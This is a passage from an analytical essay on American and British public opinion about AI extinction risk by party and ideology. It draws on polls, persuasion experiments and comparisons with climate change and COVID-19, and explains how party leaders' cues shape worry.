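Broockman and Kalla's participants lost their new opinions within two months, but they had also returned to Fox. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues tested how long the effect of a single article or video lasts. In the first of three experiments, in November 2017, they randomly assigned people to read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion to the right by 0.13 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. About two weeks later the effect was 0.21, but the increase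 is probably noise. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

The other two experiments, in July 2021, were about whether the government should break up big technology companies, which is the closest this research comes to AI. In one of them, 3,367 people watched a Fox clip against breaking up the companies, an MSNBC clip in favour, or a cookery video. Immediately afterwards, 77% of those who saw the cookery video wanted to break up at least one of nine companies, compared with 64% of those who saw the Fox clip. A week later the figures were 77% and 75%. The MSNBC clip's effect lasted better when measured by the number of companies people wanted to break up. The clip raised that number by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 after a week, and both results were statistically significant.

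Across the three experiments, neither channel was consistently more persuasive or had consistently longer-lasting effects. Some effects of a few minutes' viewing lasted for days, though the results after a week are less precise because only 54% of the people who watched the videos answered the second survey.

Regular viewers see thousands of such clips, and nobody knows how the effects add up. Baum and colleagues tried to measure whether a second article adds to the effect of the first, but their estimates were too imprecise to be useful. They calculated that an adequate test for Fox would need at least 12,146 people, even if the second article was as persuasive as the first. An advocate who gets one sympathetic segment on either channel might reasonably hope to influence some viewers for a week, but the experiments didn't measure what a year of such segments would do.

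### Fox viewers and AI

On 30 March 2023, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary about an open letter on AI that Elon Musk had signed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* describes his question as being about fears that AI "will outpace humans", and reports that she did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate the technology. Doocy was asking a Democratic administration what it was doing about a danger, which suggests that conservative outlets do not always dismiss warnings about AI.

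A conservative reporter has reasons to press a Democratic White House on almost any subject. Kurtz's column for Fox about the *New York Times* essay on AI is more informative because Trump was president again when it appeared. The same warning reached readers of a liberal newspaper and a conservative website. Two examples are too few to show how often either side's outlets take extinction seriously. To measure that, researchers would have to collect every programme that discusses the danger from AI and count how many accept it and how many dismiss it, as Feldman's team did for climate change.

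A claim about how worried Fox viewers are about AI also needs a poll that asks people both what they watch and how they feel about AI. Polls that break down results only by party are a poor substitute, as are Fox News' own polls, which sample voters rather than viewers. If a poll found that half of Republicans worried about AI, the worried share of the 57% of Republicans and Republican leaners who regularly get news from Fox News could be anywhere from 12%, if every other Republican was worried, to 88%, if no other Republican was. The true figure would almost certainly be less extreme, but the party-wide result would not show whether Fox viewers worried more or less than other Republicans.

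## Opinion polls on human extinction, by party and ideology

### Concern about AI ending humanity

Since 2023 YouGov, a British polling company, has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will bring humanity to an end. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

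Between 2023 and 2026, conservatives went from 3 points more worried than liberals about human extinction to 17 points less worried. The share of liberals who worried rose by 19 points, while the share of conservatives fell by only one, so the 2026 gap doesn't mean that conservatives lost interest in the danger. Party leaders may have contributed to the change among liberals, though these figures can't show it.

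The trend fits poorly with the stereotype that conservatives are fearful by temperament, since they should then have been much more worried than others in 2023. The stereotype that they dismiss every danger also fits poorly, because 44% of them are worried that machines will end the human race. Temperament also changes too slowly to explain a rise of 19 points in about three years.

Concern among the whole public fell before it rose. YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 37% in March 2025. Much of the rise among liberals probably came after then, since the overall figure could hardly have been so low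 if 61% of liberals had already been concerned.

In 2023, concern about AI ending humanity varied far more by age than by ideology. In a follow-up YouGov poll of 1,000 people that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. People who often used AI tools were also more concerned than people who never did (63% compared with 37%).

### Which gaps are larger than chance

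A pollster who questions a few hundred Democrats will get a slightly different answer each time, because chance decides which Democrats take part. The margin of error that pollsters publish covers the whole sample. Party groups are smaller, and a comparison between two groups combines the errors in both. The margin on the gap between them is roughly

margin = 1.96 × d × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

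where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that gave an answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. A gap larger than this is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The factor d allows for weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more than others to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise.

In August 2025, a survey that YouGov also titled YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, and its weights give a d of about 1.31. For an answer that about half of each party chose, the margin on the gap is

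1.96 × 1.31 × √(0.25/406 + 0.25/286) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points, although the published margin for the whole sample was only 3.8 points. Journalists often report party gaps of five or six points from polls of this size, and such gaps could easily be noise.

If each poll in YouGov's trend had included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, with similar weights, the margin of error on a gap would again be about 10 points. The liberals' 17-point lead in 2026 and their 19-point rise since 2023 would both clearly exceed that. The 20-point change in the gap would also exceed its margin, which would be about 15 points because the change involves four groups. The one-point fall among conservatives would be well within the margin of error.

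The conservatives' 3-point lead in 2023 is harder to classify. A pollster would need about 3,700 people in each group to distinguish it from a tie, and only a poll as large as the one on 3 April 2023 could supply that many. Even if the lead was real, it was too small to matter to a speechwriter.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. YouGov selects respondents from people who have volunteered to take surveys, whereas Pew Research Center recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses. If volunteers differ from everyone else in ways that the weights do not correct, a larger sample will not remove the resulting bias.

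### What other pollsters found about AI

Pew asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. The Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while the Republican share fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which puts it at about 59% in 2023.

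A Republican lead of about 13 points disappeared in two years, and Republicans' views changed more than Democrats' did. In YouGov's figures, only liberals' views changed. The two trends are compatible, because Pew's data end in mid-2025 and its question doesn't mention extinction. Republicans might have become less worried about chatbots at work without changing their minds about whether AI could kill everyone.

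Travis M.'s October 2025 study, *What concerns people about AI?*, also found little difference between the sides. It asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 AI issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything). None of the three measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social) predicted a person's average concern. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about two of the issues, inequality (a correlation of −.22) and discrimination (−.16).

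This result, published on the website Clearer Thinking, is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the study reported correlations for single issues only if they were stronger than .15. A gap as wide as YouGov's in 2026 amounts to a correlation of only about .17 among liberals and conservatives, so a real difference over superintelligence could have gone unreported. The study also had no separate question about extinction, although the longer description of superintelligence, which half the participants read, mentioned "the end of all life on earth".

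In 2026 the left was more concerned in every poll that broke down its results by party or ideology. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 people between 18 February and 1 March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In a September *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

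The widest gap came from a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* later that month, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

| Date | Question | Left | Right | Lead of the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
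| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov: concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| September 2026 | Landymore: at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
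| September 2026 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| September 2026 | YouGov: AI risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

Polls of the public as a whole suggest that worry is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% gave that answer to AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

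### Why the polls disagree

Polls disagree about which side worries more mostly because they were taken at different times. In the table, neither side was notably more worried until 2026, when the left was more worried on every question. Someone who cites Pew to show that AI is not a partisan issue and someone who cites YouGov to show that it is may both be right about opinion in the month their poll was taken. The polls do not show exactly when the gap opened, partly because the early 2026 poll asked about technology in general, which could include nuclear weapons.

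Three polls taken within weeks of each other in September 2026 found gaps ranging from 10 to 24 points, so this variation needs a different explanation. One reason is that a question about "AI risks" covers much more than extinction. In the survey from early 2026, Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% against 39%), economic inequality and discrimination (both 70% against 44%). Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about moral values (75% against 63%). A Democrat who calls the risks of AI very serious may be thinking of the electricity that data centres use.

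Counting only the strongest answer can also widen a gap. If 75% of each party thinks the risks are at least somewhat serious, but most Democrats choose "very" and most Republicans "somewhat", a pollster who reports only "very serious" will find a large gap that disappears when the two answers are combined. In the *Politico* poll, however, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to be "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, an answer that 17% of Americans gave, although moderate alarm was more common on the left.

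The choice between "could" and "will" also seems to affect the results. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which a person can accept while thinking that humanity will almost certainly survive. YouGov asked in early 2026 whether a technology "will cause" the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned, compared with 73% in Quinnipiac's poll seven months later. Some of that difference must be due to the date. But about 14% of YouGov's respondents gave no definite answer, against 2% of Quinnipiac's, so Quinnipiac may have gotten answers from people who had hardly any opinion. Its respondents may also have been thinking of terrorists using AI, since 52% were more concerned about people doing harm with AI, and only 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

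YouGov tested some of these problems in April 2023, after critics complained that its question took the danger for granted and came after another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the follow-up poll, it asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, moved the question about a pause later, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% said this, and 46% were concerned, the same as before. The order of the questions therefore seems to have made little difference.

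The follow-up poll also gives a reason not to treat answers about concern as probabilities. YouGov found that 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when it named no cause, but 66% were when it named nuclear weapons. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons, so the second figure should not be higher. YouGov attributes the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it. Another explanation is that people worry more about things they can picture, and a missile is easier to picture than "the end of the human race".

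Finally, pollsters divide the public differently. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, while YouGov's party tables list independents separately. *Politico* compared people by their vote, which leaves out nonvoters. YouGov's trend compares liberals with conservatives, so it leaves out moderates of both parties, whose answers often fall in between. If moderates in 2026 were less divided than liberals and conservatives, the gap between the parties was probably narrower than 17 points.

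### Support for a pause

Opinion about remedies has changed differently from worry. In June 2023, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) asked 2,000 people whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (55%) and Republicans (54%) agreed. But 63% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, a gap larger than the margin of error of about 7 points.

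The same survey broke down its results by vote in the 2020 presidential election, which allows a rough comparison with the *Politico* poll.

| Support for a pause | Democratic candidate's voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, six months, some kinds of AI | 57% | 70% |
| September 2026, development in general | 58% | 44% |

Support for a pause fell by 26 points among Trump voters but hardly changed among Biden's and then Harris's voters. Worry, by contrast, had changed on the left but not on the right.

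The comparison needs care because the electorates and the proposals differed. *Politico*'s respondents could choose to pause AI outright, on the ground that it was now advanced enough, or to continue building powerful AI for its benefits. The second option drew 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters. A pause with no end date is a bigger step than a six-month pause, and would probably have attracted less support from Trump voters in 2023 as well. Smaller changes in wording made little difference in YouGov's April 2023 experiment. Support for a six-month pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also cited their critics. But even if the new wording reduced support, it does not explain why only Trump voters' support fell.

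By subtraction, at least 16% of Trump voters and 12% of Harris voters saw a moderate or greater chance that AI could destroy humanity but did not agree that development should pause. The roofer who fears AI and distrusts regulators would be in this group.

Other remedies are far more popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. YouGov assumes in its weighting that about 32% of American adult citizens are Republicans. If the same share of Quinnipiac's sample was Republican, more than half of Republicans must have supported the standards. Even if the other 14% of respondents were all Republicans, 18 of every 32 Republicans would still have been in support, and the true figure is almost certainly higher.

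Republicans sometimes trust the federal government as a regulator more than Democrats do. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. However, trusting a government to regulate well is different from wanting it to regulate, and Trump had returned to office two months before the survey.

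### Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction that concerned Americans. About two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons or world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%).

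Party differences are clearest in answers to another question, which lets people choose up to three things they think are most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov asked Americans this question in August 2025 and again a month later, for *The Rapture* (2025). YouGov (2022) asked the same question in Britain in January 2022 and compared answers by 2019 vote.

| Cause | US, August 2025: Democrats / Republicans | US, September 2025: Democrats / Republicans | Britain, January 2022: Labour / Conservative voters |
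|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% / 55% | 53% / 50% | 47% / 44% |
| Climate change | 56% / 12% | 59% / 11% | 61% / 30% |
| Pandemic | 35% / 19% | 31% / 17% | 30% / 30% |
| Asteroid | 19% / 25% | 25% / 27% | 23% / 30% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 14% / 17% | 19% / 13% | 22% / 25% |
| AI or robots | 12% / 18% | 9% / 9% | 6% / 10% |
| Religious apocalypse | 5% / 19% | 11% / 20% | 4% / 6% |

Democrats named nuclear war as a cause of human extinction about as often as Republicans did. It was the leading cause among Republicans in both American surveys and among Conservative voters in Britain. The international survey on threat and politics had given a weak reason to expect the American right to be more concerned about war, but there is no sign of this in the answers about extinction.

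Climate change divides people more than anything else on the list. The American gap was 44 points in August and 48 in September, several times larger than any plausible margin of error. The British gap was smaller, at 31 points, because Conservative voters named climate change far more often than Republicans did. Pandemics divided Americans by about 15 points but did not divide the British, even though the same virus had killed people in both countries. That would be odd if the difference came from a fearful or complacent temperament.

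The Republicans' 6-point lead on AI in August 2025 was within the margin of error of about 7 points, and it had vanished by September. The Republican figure halved in those six weeks, slightly more than chance would usually produce, while the share of Republicans who answered "don't know" rose from 10% to 19%. A difference that disappears so quickly is weak support for any theory about how conservatives view AI.

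The question also limits respondents to three choices, so picking one danger leaves fewer choices for the others. Most Democrats pick climate change, which leaves them two. Excluding climate change, Democrats in August 2025 chose an average of 1.6 causes each and Republicans 1.9, so Republicans had more choices left for AI, asteroids and other causes. A higher figure for AI on this question therefore does not mean more worry about it. YouGov's trend is a better guide to worry because respondents can rate AI without having to drop another danger.

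British Conservative and Labour voters disagree much more about what might cause human extinction than about whether the government should plan for these threats. Only 30% of Conservative voters named climate change as a likely cause, but 78% wanted the government to develop contingency plans for it, compared with 92% of Labour voters. Support for contingency plans was 84% among Conservative voters and 83% among Labour voters for nuclear war, and 39% and 43% for AI.

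Conservative voters in Britain also thought extinction was more remote than Labour voters did. About 5% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, compared with 10% of Labour voters, and 31% thought humans would never die out, compared with 17% of Labour voters. When YouGov asked voters to choose between an environmental and a technological cause, 44% of Conservative voters chose an environmental one and 31% a technological one, compared with 63% and 22% of Labour voters.

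News can quickly make such figures out of date. When YouGov asked Britons the question again soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the share naming nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while the other causes had barely changed. That 18-point rise within weeks was nearly as large as the change among American liberals on AI over three years. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name causes without a list and found that 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, though the different method may explain some of the fall. Climate change led with 58%, and 9% named AI.

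### The end of the world as a religious event

Many Americans, especially Republicans, already expect the world to end for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. In September 2025, 68% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats believed that the end described in the Book of Revelation would happen, and 21% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats expected it in their lifetime.

This changes what a warning about "the end of the world" might mean to a listener. YouGov asked whether thinking about the end of the world made people feel excited or scared. Among Republicans, 13% were excited and 34% were equally excited and scared, compared with 6% and 14% of Democrats. A quarter of Democrats were simply scared, compared with 14% of Republicans. A pollster could easily mistake a believer's calm answer for complacency about nuclear war or AI, when the believer has a different event in mind.

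In the poll of nine causes, some people also thought a cause of extinction was likely without worrying about it. An act of God seemed at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity to 62% of Americans, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. The difference is presumably because some people trust God's judgement more than that of technology companies.

Many people apparently also expect the world to end for non-religious reasons. Social psychologists found that a third of the people they surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetimes, according to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026). Only 14% of Americans told YouGov that Revelation would come true that soon, though the two surveys used different samples and questions.

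Republicans were also more charitable than Democrats towards people who predict the date. About 43% of Republicans thought such people were mostly mentally unstable or lying, compared with 58% of Democrats, and 37% of Republicans thought they were inaccurate but honest, compared with 26% of Democrats. Respondents had just answered questions about the Rapture and were probably thinking of preachers rather than computer scientists. Even so, conservatives do not automatically dismiss someone for predicting doom.

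### Thinking extinction likely and voting on something else

Few American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rank it among their most important issues. *The Argument*, an American online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

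If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a leading political issue, then only about 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Another 4% ranked AI as a leading issue but did not think extinction likely, about one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to rank it as a leading issue. People who rank AI highly may mostly be worried about jobs.

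"Don't care" is too strong. A voter can name only two issues, and someone struggling with rent may reasonably use one on prices. Another may think that extinction is likely but centuries away, or that no politician could prevent it. The electrician who worried about engineered viruses would also have counted as not caring. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

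People may also rank extinction low because they have never considered how much worse it would be than a disaster with survivors. These pollsters asked how likely extinction is, how much it worries people and what the government should do. None asked people to compare the two outcomes, so the results can't show whether liberals and conservatives judge the loss of all future generations differently.

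## How worry has followed party leaders on climate, COVID-19 and AI

In YouGov's polls, liberals became much more worried between 2023 and 2026 that AI would end humanity, while conservatives hardly changed. Donald Trump returned to the White House during those years and backed faster AI development, so cues from party leaders are an obvious possible explanation. If that is right, the public's views should shift after the leaders' views do. Climate change and COVID-19 allow a better test of this than AI does, because researchers have had longer to work out whether leaders or the public shifted first.

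### How the parties drew apart on climate change

In 2001, a small majority of Republicans thought pollution from human activity was the main cause of rising temperatures. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that just over a quarter thought so in March 2026.

| Gallup question | Period | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 | 72% | 59% | 52% |
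| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2026 | 90% | 65% | 28% |
| Worry "a great deal" about warming | Average, 2009–2016 | 49% | 29% | 15% |
| Worry "a great deal" about warming | Average since 2017 | 69% | 45% | 11% |

The gap between the parties on the cause of warming grew from 20 points to 62, and they are nearly as far apart on what to do. In a Pew survey in March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), that gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

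The public as a whole may have moved very little. With the three groups weighted equally, an average of 61% chose human causes in both years. Party leaders may have persuaded their supporters in opposite directions, or people may have changed party. A Republican who accepted the science in 2001 and calls herself an independent today lowers the Republican figure without changing her mind. Gallup's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gallup doesn't survey the same people each year.

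In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) examined whether public opinion or politicians' statements changed first. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 into a running measure of climate scepticism, and used software to track what politicians of each party said in the news. Republican scepticism rose after Democratic politicians spoke up more for climate science. According to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict changes in what politicians said, so the politicians were apparently not just following their voters.

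The cues that mattered most came from the other party. A Republican may not have needed to hear a Republican senator deny the problem, because hearing Democrats champion it already marked it as a Democratic cause. Merkley and Stecula also showed about 3,000 Americans a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a politician of one party, and the results were consistent with this. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs whose workers are not typical of the country.

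Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who took in more political news were more sceptical about climate change, but news made no difference to their views on evolution. Politicians argue far more about climate change than about evolution, so this difference fits party cues better than a general conservative distrust of science.

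Merkley and Stecula's data end before the largest change in Democrats' worry, which has averaged 20 points higher since 2017 than in the eight years before. Democratic leaders had been calling for action all along, but in 2017 Trump became president, and Democrats may have reacted against him much as Republicans had reacted against Democrats. They may also have reasoned, regardless of party loyalty, that a danger grows when the government stops working against it. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response, because the public wants more of something when the government supplies less. Weather may also have contributed, since Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in each of three years with unusually warm winters, including 2017.

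### COVID-19, Ebola and Zika

Conservatives were less frightened of COVID-19 than liberals, although a new and deadly virus should have frightened them more if they were more fearful by nature. Conway (2020) called this puzzling in *Why Conservatives and Liberals Are Not Experiencing the Same Pandemic*. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* cites seven American studies as finding that Republicans and conservatives were less concerned or saw less risk. In *Polarization and the Pandemic* (2020), by the non-profit More in Common, 59% of the group furthest to the left ("Progressive Activists") thought they were likely to catch the virus, compared with 17% of the group furthest to the right ("Devoted Conservatives").

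Behaviour differed too. *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States* describes a study of location data from 15 million smartphones, in which people in counties that voted for Trump in 2016 were 14% less likely to practise social distancing.

In 2014, when Barack Obama was president, the parties' positions were reversed. Republican politicians talked about Ebola more often and with more alarm than Democrats did. Ordinary Republicans were also more concerned, according to Voter Study Group, an American research project. In 2016 politicians argued over what else to include in the funding bill for Zika, a virus spread mostly by mosquitoes, but the outbreak got less coverage than Ebola, and the gaps in concern between the parties were small and inconsistent. A fixed difference in temperament can't explain why the parties swapped positions between Ebola and COVID-19.

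In late February and early March 2020, Trump said that COVID-19 was "very much under control" and would disappear. The share of Republicans who were concerned about it fell from 68% in mid-February to 52% by 10 March, even though the virus was spreading. That 16-point fall would exceed the margin of error of about 10 points even if each poll had included only 300 Republicans.

Trump then restricted travel from Europe and declared a national emergency, and Republican concern rose until early April. By late May, as Trump pressed to reopen the country, it was back at 68%. The rise in March is weak evidence that Republicans were following party cues, since businesses and schools were closing and everyone had new reasons for alarm. The earlier fall is much better evidence because it happened while events were giving people more reason to worry.

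Conservatives might instead have played down the virus because they disliked the measures against it, as solution aversion predicts, or because fewer of them had seen its effects. *Why are conservatives less concerned about the coronavirus (COVID-19) than liberals?* (2021) compared these explanations in four studies of more than 3,000 people over almost ten months. Political beliefs about COVID-19 that gave conservatives a motive to worry less explained the difference in concern better than either personal experience with the virus or exposure to conservative messages and trust in them.

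This result is weaker evidence against party cues than it seems, because the test could easily have missed their influence. People can learn the president's view from their neighbours without watching any conservative media. Their opinions of lockdowns may also have come from their party, in which case the cue's influence would appear in the results as the effect of a political belief.

Solution aversion also doesn't fit the timing well. At first, 86% of Republicans supported closing businesses and 81% supported limits on non-essential travel. As Trump and some Republican governors pushed to reopen, support fell to 65% and 52%. The shift was greatest among Republicans who paid attention to politics, who were most likely to know what their leaders were saying.

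Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support one severe restriction. The Voter Study Group found that 48% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats would have barred even American citizens from entering the country until the outbreak ended. Republicans may have been following Trump, who had stressed travel bans, but conservatives may also find border closures easier to accept than restaurant closures.

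Local exposure to COVID-19 is the weakest explanation for the gap in concern between the parties. In the large urban areas with the most cases, the gap grew from 6 to 12 points between March and June 2020, and it also grew in smaller cities and rural areas. *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States* also describes a study of daily reports from more than a million Americans, in which party predicted how much people cut back their movements and social contact much better than local case numbers did.

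People who were more easily disgusted were more concerned about all three viruses, but neither party's members were more easily disgusted than the other's. In *Of pathogens and party lines*, socially conservative Democrats took more precautions than other Democrats, but social conservatism made no such difference among Republicans. Party affiliation may have cancelled out the extra caution that socially conservative Republicans would otherwise have shown.

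*Is COVID-19 scary?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes two surveys from the spring of 2020 in which conservatives estimated a lower risk to the country than liberals did, but a higher risk of dying themselves.

### Experiments with party cues

Dates can only suggest a cause, so researchers have also run experiments in which chance decides who learns a leader's position.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported four such studies in 2003, using welfare policy proposals. People's opinions depended almost entirely on which party they believed supported a proposal, even when its content clashed with their ideology. They denied that their party had influenced them but thought it would influence others.

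Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used Trump's habit of supporting both sides of an issue at different times. In their first experiment, published in 2019 and described in BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they surveyed 1,300 Americans on subjects such as guns, immigration and the minimum wage. They told some respondents that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported a conservative one, and told the rest nothing about his views. Many people followed him in either direction. Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among those who moved most, even when the policy was liberal.

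In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues. Several weeks beforehand, they asked each participant how much they cared about each issue. They scored opposition to the liberal position as −1, "don't know" as 0 and support as 1.

| Trump's cue | Republicans who did not care at all about the issue | Republicans who cared very much |
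|---|---|---|
| Liberal position | 0.32 towards the liberal side | 0.22 towards the liberal side |
| Conservative position | 0.06 towards the conservative side (not significant) | 0.18 towards the conservative side |

Turning an opponent into a supporter changes that person's score by 2, so an effect of 0.22 equals converting 11 people in every 100, which is a large effect for one sentence in a survey. Caring about an issue seemed to make Republicans more resistant to a liberal cue, but the margins of error around 0.32 and 0.22 overlap a good deal, so that finding is less certain than the effect of the cue itself.

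There is much less evidence about cues on AI policy. In a poll by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025), 57% of Democrats opposed a bill to stop states from regulating AI when the question named no politician. After reading that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, about 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The same people answered both questions, and the wording differed in other ways, so Trump's name may not have caused the difference.

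*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* reports an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Learning Trump's or Joe Biden's position often moved their supporters more than the messages did, but people responded to the messages just as much when their own leader disagreed. A Trump supporter who heard him reject a halt in AI development would probably start out less favourable to one, but a good argument should still move them as much as if they hadn't heard his view.

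### Where party leaders stand on AI

*How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies and finds broad support in both parties for early AI policy, including some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the lack of a settled party position on AI for supporters to follow.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued the following March, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that the order had made the sides clearer, though few leaders had yet taken a strong stand.

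Trump had made his own position clear by September 2026. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) recounts that he called criticism of AI a "hoax", and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to lead, and rejected a slowdown that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported.

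Many Republicans publicly disagreed with Trump. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, normally a staunch Trump ally, was leading what *Politico* called a "populist push" against AI (Raw Story, *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession*, 2026). Steve Bannon, a conservative commentator and former Trump strategist, joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in calling for more oversight (Hale, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, 2026).

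Some of the disagreement has little to do with extinction. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas and a strong Trump supporter, asked state regulators to stop issuing new permits amid a fight over data centres. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and promoted an AI "bill of rights", which failed (Politico's *Poll*, 2026).

Democrats' message has been more consistent, though it came late. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Liberals therefore hear Trump dismiss the danger and Democrats ask for safeguards, while conservatives hear prominent people on their own side contradict each other.

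Many Republican voters don't share Trump's view of AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told *Politico* that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* draws a similar conclusion from a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Accelerationism is the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, about half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

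### The reputations of AI companies

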